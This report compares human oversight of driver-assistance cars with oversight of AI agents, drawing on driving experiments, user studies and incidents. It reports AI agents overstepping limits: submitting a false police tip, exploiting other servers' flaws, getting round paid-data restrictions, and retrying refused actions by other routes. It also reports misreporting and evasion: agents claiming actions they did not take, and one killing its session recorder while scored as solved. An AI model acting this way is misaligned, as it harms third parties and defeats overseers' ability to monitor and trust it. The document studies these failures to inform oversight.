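| Training offered | Drivers who said they used it |
|---|---|
| Audio messages while driving | 27 of 31 (87%) |
| Video while parked | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Flip-book | 34 of 61 (56%) |

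Recordings from the car broadly confirm the figure for the audio messages. Of the 31 drivers, 23 played all six messages and five played none. But drivers appeared inattentive throughout 13 of the 54 listening sessions.

I think 87% is close to the most a carmaker could hope for. These drivers were in an unfamiliar car, and a researcher had just asked them to use an unfamiliar feature and pointed out where to find help. They were also being paid and filmed. An owner who is late for work has none of these reasons to listen. The messages were safe to play partly because the researchers had chosen where the car offered them, and choosing safe places would be much harder across every road in the country. Greatbatch and colleagues did not test whether any of the training worked.

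Most drivers learn to use driver assistance by trial and error. In one survey that Greatbatch and colleagues review, the owner's manual was the most common source of information for early adopters, yet fewer than half had consulted it. In another study, more than 75% of participants had received some instruction at the dealership, but fewer than 17% described it as formal. Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, which funded the CHAT study, doubted that anyone reads car manuals.

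Dealers meet every buyer of a new car, but the owners in Greatbatch and colleagues' focus groups disliked the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff, even though they preferred to learn in the car. Dealers also never meet many of the people who end up driving. Private sales bypass them, and about two in five vehicles in fatal US crashes had someone other than the registered owner at the wheel, as did the car in the Xiaomi crash. Training built into the car can reach borrowers and second owners, which is a strong argument for putting it there.

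Training can also make people use the automation more. On the outward journey, drivers offered the audio messages had the Level 2 system on for 74% of the time, compared with 55% for those offered the video. The difference was smaller and statistically unreliable on the way back. If the outward difference is real, the audio group would encounter about a third more system errors over the same distance. Their miss rate would have to be about a quarter lower than the video group's for both groups to miss the same number.

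The benefit to customers as a whole depends on how many take the training and how much of it lasts. If c₀ is the catch rate without training, c₁ the catch rate just after it, u the share of drivers who take it and r the share of the gain that remains, then:

average catch rate = c₀ + u × r × (c₁ − c₀)

The table uses the results from Ebadi and Roberts, 24% for placebo and 92% for practice. The values of r are guesses, so the table is only illustrative.

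| Drivers who take the training | Catch rate if the whole gain lasts | Catch rate if a quarter of it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 83% | 39% |
| 40% | 51% | 31% |
| 10% | 31% | 26% |

Even excellent training does little for the average customer if only one buyer in ten takes it or most of the benefit fades. The formula also assumes that people who skip the training are like those who take it. Those who skip it may well be less careful, in which case voluntary training would reach the people who need it least. Compulsory training would raise uptake but not stop the benefit from fading.

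### Which assumptions can training repair?

Training helps most with the assumption that the overseer knows what the system cannot do. This knowledge can also help overseers focus their attention where errors are most likely. Suppose that nine tenths of a car's errors happen in one tenth of the driving, such as at merges and roadworks. A driver who knows this can watch closely for 6 minutes in an hour and be alert for 90% of the errors. Without that knowledge, the driver would have to watch just as closely for 54 minutes to cover the same share, well beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Nobody watches with equal care throughout a drive, but a Level 2 driver must still watch the road the whole time.

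Training drivers on a system's limits works only for limits that the manufacturer knows about and the driver can see coming. A Level 3 driver who is reading will not see a merge ahead. A software update can also change the limits, leaving a driver who learned them at purchase watching for the wrong things. DeGuzman and Donmez found that training helped more with the events it covered, which is a concern because the most dangerous failure may be one that nobody thought to include.

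Training can also give the driver a routine to follow after a takeover request, which makes a good decision more likely. It does much less to keep the driver attentive over many uneventful trips, as the Tempe crash showed. People who have stopped looking usually need an intervention at that moment, such as a camera that detects their inattention and a car that responds.

Training also cannot lengthen the time between an alert and a crash. Responding 0.8 seconds sooner at 116 km/h saves about 26 metres, which could be enough to avoid some crashes. But the Xiaomi driver responded within about a second of the alert, so training could hardly have made her response faster. It could have helped her only by prompting her to act before the alert, and only if the roadworks were visible by then.

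## How far does the comparison between drivers and users of AI agents hold?

Users of AI agents seldom face a deadline like the 2 to 4 seconds that the Xiaomi driver had. If an agent asks for permission to delete a folder while its user is at lunch, it can wait until the user returns. Much of the driving research is about how drivers respond within seconds, so this difference is a good reason to doubt that the research applies to agents at all.

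### What waiting changes

The doubt is justified for acting in time, the last of the five steps in any intervention. An agent that stops before a risky action removes that step, but the user still has to attend to the request, notice what is wrong, understand it and choose well. Without the fifth step, the overseer who manages each step 90% of the time catches 66% of errors instead of 59%. Extra time may also improve the other four steps, but only if the user spends it checking.

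Waiting also has a cost. People use agents to save time, and an agent that pauses at noon and gets its answer at five has lost an afternoon. If it asks often, the time limit comes back in another form:

time per decision = time the user will spend on oversight ÷ number of decisions

A user who is willing to spend ten minutes overseeing a job in which the agent makes 60 requests has 10 seconds for each, the same as the minimum a Level 3 driver gets under the UN rule. The user may also have three agents running at once. Drivers get far fewer requests. Even the Dutch driving assessors, who got unusually many, had only about one every seven minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them.

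An agent also gives its user time to respond only if it pauses before acting. An agent with standing permission to send email can send the wrong attachment while its user is reading something else, so the chance to stop it passes before the user knows about it.

### Other differences

| | Driver | User of an AI agent | Whose job is harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds | Unlimited if the agent stops, perhaps none if it does not | Usually the driver's |
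| Who raises the alarm | The car at Level 3, the driver at Level 2 | The agent, an automatic check or the user | Depends on the product |
| Is the error visible? | Often, through the windscreen | Often not, because wrong work can look like right work | The user's |
| Can anyone undo the action? | Not a crash | Often, but not a leaked password | The driver's |
| Skill needed to judge it | Driving | Whatever the task requires | Often the user's |
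| Number of decisions | A few an hour | Possibly dozens an hour | The user's |

Users of AI agents have an advantage over drivers because they can often undo an error that they missed at the time, for example by restoring a deleted file or an earlier version of a document. But they still have to notice the error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes one run in which an agent deleted its environment's installed packages and another in which it killed the process that was recording its session, with the task still scored as solved. If a backup service keeps deleted photographs for 30 days, the user's time budget is 30 days, and someone who first opens the folder in the third month is too late to restore them.

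Lack of skill is a bigger problem with agents than with cars. Nearly everyone who buys a car can drive, whereas people often give an agent a task because they cannot do it themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that anyone who approves an agent's steps has to assess each one as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and past actions. Their position paper does not measure this, but the point is hard to dispute. Any driver can see that a car is heading for a wall, but someone who cannot program will not see that a new website stores its customers' passwords unprotected.

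An AI agent's worst errors may also be the hardest to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about different kinds of failure, and the users considered the more severe ones harder to notice. This finding reflects their opinions, since the study did not test how well they noticed failures. Still, drivers have some protection that users of agents lack, because the most dangerous obstacles on a road tend to be large and therefore easier to see.

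### Drivers with and without a warning

Researchers from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars staged nearly the same hazard with and without a warning. Their results are the most useful driving evidence for understanding oversight of AI agents, because a person overseeing any machine may or may not get a warning.

In the version without a warning, 76 people supervised a nearly perfect assistance system for 30 minutes on a test track, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then left the lane, revealing a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about 3 seconds ahead. The test car neither braked nor alerted the driver, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*).

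*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a closer analysis of the same drivers, found that all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds as they approached the obstacle. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help either. Of the 30 who had to do so, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. The researchers had explained the system's limits to everyone, and 60 of the drivers had received detailed classroom training. Yet 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and about half never steered.

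These drivers paid attention and noticed, but did not understand in time that the car would do nothing. Everyone who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. But the researchers asked about trust only after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

Pipkorn and colleagues call this case a declared system limitation and reserve "silent failure" for a system that is not working as intended. A manufacturer can describe a known limitation in the manual, but not an unforeseen fault. The driver gets no signal in either case, so both are silent failures in the broader sense.

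*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) tested drivers who were given a warning, again using the balloon car but with a simulated Level 3 system that let them use a phone or read. Seventeen drivers received a takeover request 9 seconds before they would reach the obstacle, and another 16 received one 18 seconds before. None of the 33 crashed, whereas 8 of the 30 drivers who met a balloon car without a warning had crashed. The warned drivers had all switched off the automation before the obstacle came into view, so they had little reason to expect the car to deal with it.

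A system can also achieve this without a warning. Another 15 drivers in the same experiment used adaptive cruise control, which controls the speed but leaves the steering to the driver. They got no warning, and none of them crashed either. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, this is probably because people who are already steering do not expect the system to steer for them. A comparable AI product would draft an email but leave the user to send it.

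Warnings also have to come early enough. Three of the drivers who had 18 seconds needed 10 or more to switch off the automation. Two fumbled the buttons, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was busy with a phone and a notebook. With only 9 seconds, they would probably have responded too late. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment in which 17 drivers took over shortly before traffic cones came into view. Nobody crashed, but the drivers had practised the route through the cones beforehand.

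*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that all the drivers in these experiments worked for Volvo, but not as test drivers or on automated driving. They had more instruction than most customers get and a researcher in the car, so customers might well do worse. But some drivers may have tried less hard to avoid a balloon than they would a real car.

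The researchers also knew where the obstacle was. A real car following a van may not detect a stationary vehicle hidden in front of the van. The experiments therefore show that people can use a timely warning, but they do not show how often a car would give one.

### When a Level 3 car fails silently

DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, and Dresden University of Technology tested what happens when an automated car doesn't warn the driver to take over. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a 40-minute test-track drive with 49 people who had never used a highly automated car. They could read or answer email, as a Level 3 driver may, while a safety driver secretly controlled the car with a joystick. The car first signaled them to take over. After several more minutes of normal driving, it drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without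 warning.

Nobody took over safely in time. Six people regained control late, when the car was already partly in the other lane, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. DEKRA does not give the outcome for the remaining three. After a clear request to take over, drivers had their hands on the wheel in 5.1 seconds on average. Four people never tried to take control, but it is unclear whether this was after a request or during the drift.

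DEKRA's *Multitasking Has Its Limits* (2022) describes an earlier test with 36 people, in which some drivers had a task on a tablet and others only had to watch the car. Everyone took over successfully after a false alarm. When the car made an error without warning, 58% to 89% of the tablet users failed to correct it in time, depending on the error, as did 24% to 61% of those who only had to watch.

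Among the watchers, more than 60% failed when the car drove over a stop line, more than 30% when it drifted out of its lane, and 24% when it swerved suddenly around an obstacle that did not exist. The groups were small, so these percentages are rough. Anyone can feel a swerve, but a car that rolls smoothly over a stop line feels normal, and the driver has to remember that it should have stopped. Many of an agent's errors are also hard to notice because they look normal, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

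Sebastian Pannasch, a professor of engineering psychology, expects that automated cars will not recognise and report every critical situation (TU Dresden, *Automated driving*, 2022). He and his colleagues found that less than a tenth of the published research dealt with such failures. Most of what researchers know about take-overs therefore concerns cases in which the car has already recognised the problem.

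### Does the agent recognise its own errors?

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have adapted the levels of driving automation to AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a different scale, based on the user's role. At its fourth level, the user is an "approver" whom the agent consults only in specified risk scenarios.

An agent that asks its user for approval resembles a car with conditional automation (Level 3) that asks its driver to take over, but the two requests can mean different things. The car is supposed to ask because it has detected a situation it cannot handle. An agent may ask only because an action belongs to a certain category, such as deleting files, whether or not anything is wrong. It could then ask about a hundred harmless deletions but continue without alerting the user after miscalculating an invoice.

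An agent that stops and asks therefore resembles a Level 3 car only if it recognises its own errors, and agents are unreliable at this. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced faults into the software tools that agents were using. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without an introduced fault, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they spotted wrong values. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference. The six models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the best current models.

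Stronger models also have trouble with their own mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, on software they had to extend in stages. After a failed stage, the agents failed to notice the earlier errors 94.9% of the time. They had already missed these errors once, so the figure does not describe errors in general. The agents' own tests also gave little assurance, since only 52.7% of the stages that ended with those tests passing also passed the hidden tests.

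An agent could instead ask for help whenever its confidence falls. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents became less confident partway through a task, but their confidence fell equally whether they went on to succeed or fail. Such requests would therefore interrupt good and bad work alike. A request also does not prove that the agent needed a person. On three tasks in *AutoBuddy* (2026), a simulated workplace, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask in every run, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed the same tasks without fault in all nine attempts.

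The type of task matters too. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, software agents overlooked the error when reasoning in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed many of the mistakes. Agents that operate a computer usually noticed a mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had less feedback to help them find and confirm a fix. The same product could therefore give useful warnings when writing well-tested code but few when booking a holiday. SAE's levels allow for this in cars because they apply to a feature under set conditions, not the whole vehicle.

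If w is the share of errors that the agent flags, the user's overall catch rate is:

catch rate = w × (catch rate for flagged errors) + (1 − w) × (catch rate for silent errors)

Suppose that an agent flags 60% of its errors, and that the user catches 95% of those and half of the rest, or 77% overall. If a better version flags 80% and the user stays just as careful, the overall rate rises to 86%. But if the user comes to rely on the flags and catches only 5% of the unflagged errors, the rate is 77% again. These numbers are invented, but DEKRA's tablet users failed about twice as often as the watchers, which shows how much can depend on whether people are still looking.

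The users' job depends on who has to find the errors that a product does not report, even if its maker calls it autonomous. If the users do, the product resembles partial automation (Level 2), even if it asks for permission every few minutes. Mitchell and colleagues note that chatbot companies tell people that the system can make mistakes and advise them to check important information. That is a Level 2 instruction, and it still applies when the chatbot becomes an agent that also asks for approval.

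### What carries over to agents

The Chalmers result that applies best to users of AI agents is that people can look straight at an error and still expect the machine to handle it. This expectation had nothing to do with how fast they could steer. A user who sees an agent enter the wrong date in a form may assume that the agent has a reason for it or will correct it later. More time would help that user only if something made them doubt the assumption.

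A warning can also draw attention to itself instead of to the problem. Pipkorn describes an experiment on public roads in which 30 drivers each received four take-over requests. In 72% of cases, they looked first at the instrument panel, where the request appeared. Their attention to the road took up to 15 seconds to return to its normal level, and a few drivers switched off the automation without first looking ahead. Similarly, a user could read an approval prompt carefully without opening the file it concerns.

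One bad experience doesn't necessarily make people careful for long, either. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a simulator study of Level 3 driving, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that trust fell immediately after a failure but recovered fully over time. Drivers monitored the car more when the failure started and less as soon as it ended. Users who notice an agent make a serious mistake may likewise check its work closely for a while and then stop, though losing a document might affect them for longer than a simulated fault affects drivers.

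The numbers from driving studies do not transfer to AI agents. Take-over times include moving hands and feet, which a user at a desk does not have to do, and a 10-second minimum is meaningless for an agent that can wait for hours. The failure rates are just as specific to driving because they depend on the speed, the obstacle and the track, so nobody can convert a 28% crash rate at 70 km/h into the share of mistaken payments that a user would let through.

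## Do users notice the mistakes AI agents make?

Users often miss AI agents' mistakes, even when they know the subject. In one experiment, 36 people who could program checked an AI agent's code and fixed only 28 of the 71 errors that came without a warning. They felt confident about most of the faulty code they accepted. Most other studies of how people check agents' work have recruited software developers or employees of technology companies, who have more relevant skill than a typical buyer. Very few have tested ordinary consumers.

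### Errors that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each participant six short programming tasks and a coding agent that edited the program directly. Participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each solution had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

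The researchers controlled the agent's output so that each participant got six programs. Two were correct, and two had an error that made the checks fail, along with a comment explaining the problem. The other two passed the checks but had a silent defect, meaning they broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

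Participants readily spotted the errors that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 39% of the silent defects. They fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, so the average could have been much higher or lower if the researchers had chosen different defects. The tasks were also short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said that a serious task would have deserved more checking.

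### Most people checked, but often the wrong thing

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, which provides measurements for steps much like the five that any overseer has to complete.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received a program with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
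| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, which makes 28.

People most often went wrong when choosing what to check. Many reran the example that came with the task, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Neither check would necessarily reveal that the program mishandled refunds. One participant did better by noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capitalization, as required. The program failed as soon as that requirement was tested.

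A reminder to check the agent's work would therefore have achieved little, because nearly everyone already did some checking. Participants needed an idea of what might be wrong. In five attempts, they ran the right test and produced output that exposed the defect, but did not realise what it meant. This is similar to the Chalmers drivers who looked straight at an obstacle and still expected the car to deal with it.

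Attempts took 10.8 minutes on average when the participant found a silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Correcting a defect also takes time, so this difference does not prove that slower checking finds more errors. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, and may have spent that time reading and thinking.

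The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart rate with a watch, but neither reliably distinguished successful checks from unsuccessful ones. A laptop camera would have much more trouble detecting whether someone looking at code was thinking about refunds than a car has detecting that its driver is looking at a phone.

### Skill helps, but confidence is a poor guide

The success rate rose with programming skill, as participants rated it themselves.

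| Self-rated skill in the programming language | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The groups at either end of the skill range were very small. The six beginners had two silent defects each and fixed about two of the 12, so one more success would have raised their rate to 25%. The trend across all 36 participants was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). It is still plausible, because someone who cannot follow a program has few ways to guess where it might fail. Even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the defects.

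People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not measurably better at finding defects than people who rarely did. People do not necessarily learn how a system fails by using it regularly, because they cannot learn from errors they do not notice.

Feedback may be more useful than experience. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, more of their checks suited the task and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from growing used to the tasks. Practice with correction also worked well for drivers in the simulator.

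In everyday use, nobody tells people which of the last three documents they approved contained a mistake. The 28% from the first round is therefore a better guide than the overall 39% to how people perform without such feedback.

Participants also rated their confidence that each solution met all the requirements, on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) in which they missed a silent defect. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, averaging 4.30 compared with 4.12 for missed defects in the first round, and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second. Seeing their earlier mistakes did not make participants noticeably less confident.

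Dissanayake and colleagues also report that less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. This is a particular problem for products that let people do work beyond their ability, because a beginner who feels as sure as an expert sees no reason to ask a colleague to check the code.

People judged their own thoroughness somewhat better. They rated it 4.14 out of 5 when they found the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. A rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Asking users "How carefully did you check this?" might therefore be more informative than asking "Are you sure?", but only if their usual answers are available for comparison.

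### A single success may be enough to relax

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defective program came directly after one that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they received one correct program in between.

Those 11 attempts came from six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, not conclusive. It agrees with the driving experiment in which monitoring increased when a failure began and dropped as soon as it ended.

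The researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI fit the same pattern. One user said they checked a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

If the effect is real, it would be a particular problem for reliable agents. For example, if people catch 50% of silent errors straight after a visible failure and 9% at all other times, and one task in 20 follows a visible failure, they would catch about 11% overall. In the experiment, one task in three failed visibly, so participants had far more reminders that the agent could be wrong than users of a reliable agent would get.

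### A clearer record of the agent's steps

Many people use agents for errands that don't require programming. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser and the user sees a written record of every step, with screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

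In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could correct it at any time. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping basket went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes from a website. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium produced a wrong answer.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. In the pizza order that went wrong, the agent's record listed three items, and the participant believed it even though the basket held only two. Consumers could have made these checks as well as technology workers could, because counting the items in a basket takes no special training.

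The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks also differed between formats, so some of the gap may be due to task difficulty.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A summary of the process can easily mislead, because a sensible plan can still contain a mistake in one step. For example, an agent might visit the official website, find the price list and multiply by four, but read the price from the wrong row.

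In the third study, the researchers tested a new interface that combined the best features. It listed each requirement with a tick, question mark or cross, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant part of the record. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows of the table were calculated from the published averages.

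| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught 54% of the errors both with and without the new interface, and the small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy also overstates how well participants did, because approving every answer without reading it would have scored 50%. A study of 12 people could easily have missed a real improvement, though, and catching the same number of errors in less time is still a benefit.

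More worryingly, people using the new interface who accepted a wrong answer were more confident than those who caught one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. The interface showed a tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if that record was wrong. The researchers had prepared the highlighted evidence by hand, and an automatic version might have been less accurate.

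The 54% catch rate is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. The participants' only job was to judge the answers, and they could use the web freely. Many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not put in that much effort in ordinary life, especially when little was at stake.

### How working developers check

Professional developers take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who had used coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and mostly reviewed the result afterwards.

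Some were very strict. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. But the interviews revealed four common shortcuts:

- assuming that the agent had followed its plan, and reviewing the plan instead of the work
- treating code that passed its tests as correct
- skimming the results for anything odd
- trusting the agent when the subject was unfamiliar.

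The first two rely on the kinds of evidence that misled people in the experiments, where faulty programs passed their checks and wrong answers came from processes that looked reasonable. They still make sense for developers who have good tests, and reading everything would use up much of the time an agent saves.

The fourth shortcut is the most relevant to consumers. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided it "looked legit", and released it. Developers fall back on this kind of trust when a task goes beyond their own knowledge. A person with no programming experience who has an agent build a website is in that position for the whole task.

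Developers also did much of their oversight before the agent started. They banned certain actions, such as deleting particular files, agreed on a plan with the agent, and divided large jobs into pieces they could test separately. Only someone who understands a job knows where to divide it. Skilled users can therefore ask for work that is easier to check, which may give them a larger advantage in practice than in an experiment where everyone checks the same finished work. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors the developers caught, so the interviews cannot show how well these methods worked.

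People forget many of the mistakes they notice, so asking them how often they notice mistakes would not settle the question. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 gave a specific example of the kind of failure the study was about. The users recognised many more failures when they read descriptions of them. Of the 16 people who read about an agent flattering its user too much, 13 had experienced it, but nobody in the study had mentioned it unprompted.

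The same researchers collected 6,623 accounts of failures from Reddit posts. In about one in ten, the agent had reported doing something it had not done, such as updating a file. Users who read only the agent's summary cannot catch this error. One of the experienced users had learned to inspect the changes to the files instead. The Reddit posts include only failures that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many went unnoticed.

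### A false tip to the police

Trained staff can also miss an agent's mistakes for a long time. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, where a spam filter had flagged it and kept it from investigators.

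In an automated test, the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website did not describe the perpetrator. It left the name field empty.

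A reviewer who only compared the model's actions with the list of banned ones might therefore have found nothing wrong, while someone who read the message would have seen the problem immediately. Like the automatic checks in the programming experiment, the list covered only the problems its writers had thought of.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October in a report on several kinds of unintended action. Its models had also exploited software flaws on other organisations' servers and got round restrictions on data available only for a fee. Anthropic said that in most cases, when Claude could not complete a task, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some incidents involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies.

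The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has expertise, records of its tests and strong reasons to look for such behaviour, so the delay is a clear counterexample to the idea that only untrained users overlook an agent's errors. But it does not measure how well the staff can spot them, because neither Fortune nor Bot Mutiny reported that anyone had read the record of that run and judged it harmless. The test was automated, so quite possibly nobody had looked. The failure would then be one of attention, the first step, as it was with the Uber operator in Tempe.

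Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also began modifying its training to make the behaviour less likely. Both measures reduce the need for a person to notice false tips in time.

### What is known about consumers

There is very little direct evidence on how ordinary people oversee agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed 31 people using agents such as OpenAI's Operator, which carries out tasks on websites. Fourteen of them ran into at least one operational error, and many struggled to recover. Operator generally froze without an error message, and users blamed incompatible websites, their computer's security settings or themselves. They could see that something had gone wrong but did not understand what. Because these failures were visible, the study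 provides little evidence about whether people would notice errors with no visible sign.

AI agents can fail silently, as happened with Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. Its agent wrote access-control code that let in the people it should have blocked. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), the flaw went unnoticed and ended up in more than 170 apps. One way to find such a flaw is to test the app as someone it should keep out, but programmers are more likely than customers to do that. As with the car crashes, we can't tell from this figure how many other people spotted and corrected a similar flaw.

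The largest relevant experiment with the public studied chatbot advice rather than agents. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source.

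| | Chatbots alone, on average | People using the chatbots | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% | No better |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% | No better |

The chatbots alone were at least 60 percentage points better at naming a condition than the people who used them. A company that tested only the chatbot would have badly overestimated how much it would help the public. The same could happen with an agent that performs well in a laboratory if its safety depends on what the user contributes.

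But the gap does not measure how well people catch errors. Part of the problem was that users often left out facts the chatbots needed. In other conversations, the chatbot mentioned the right condition among several suggestions, and the user did not choose it. That is closer to an oversight failure, because the user had to judge which suggestion was correct. The trial also used older models, including GPT-4o, and participants acted out scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms. It had no group of doctors using the same chatbots, so it cannot show how much medical training would have helped.

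None of these studies gave consumers and trained evaluators the same agent errors to find. The 1,053 participants in an experiment on approval prompts were testers, not people using an agent for their own purposes. The evidence so far suggests that consumers will catch fewer errors than skilled users when the task requires knowledge they lack, as with the beginners in the programming experiment. On familiar errands the gap may be small, though technology workers still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. Consumers may have an advantage when the agent is handling their own affairs, because they know details such as their children's ages and what the family can afford.

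The size of the gap between trained evaluators and consumers in catching errors is unknown, and small studies are unlikely to establish it. If trained evaluators caught 40% of errors and consumers 30%, an experiment in which each person reviewed one piece of faulty work would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The programming experiment had 36 people, only six of them beginners.

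## Do approval prompts make users effective overseers?

In the largest published test of approval prompts, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, and did worse after answering many prompts. An automatic check stopped almost nine in ten of the same commands. The company that published the test sells the product containing the check. The participants were professional testers working outside their own projects, so consumers might do better or worse. But surveys, usage data and older research on security warnings also suggest that asking people for permission often fails to make them careful.

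### What a prompt asks the user to judge

Suppose a coding agent asks to run the command "python3 setup.py". This looks like a routine installation, but it will run whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example to explain why users can't make an informed choice when they see a command but not its effects. A careful user would have to open the file, work out what the code does and decide whether they want that.

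According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the prompts in some products contain even less. They ask only whether to allow an action, without any context, so the user more or less has to guess. Companies have better displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit. But most prompts in real products are about running a command, and the user typically sees only one line of code.

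Users may answer every prompt correctly and still not get what they want. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had seen agents do more than anyone asked while staying within their permissions. Agents also try other routes after a refusal, so a user who refuses one command may soon see a prompt for a different command with the same purpose.

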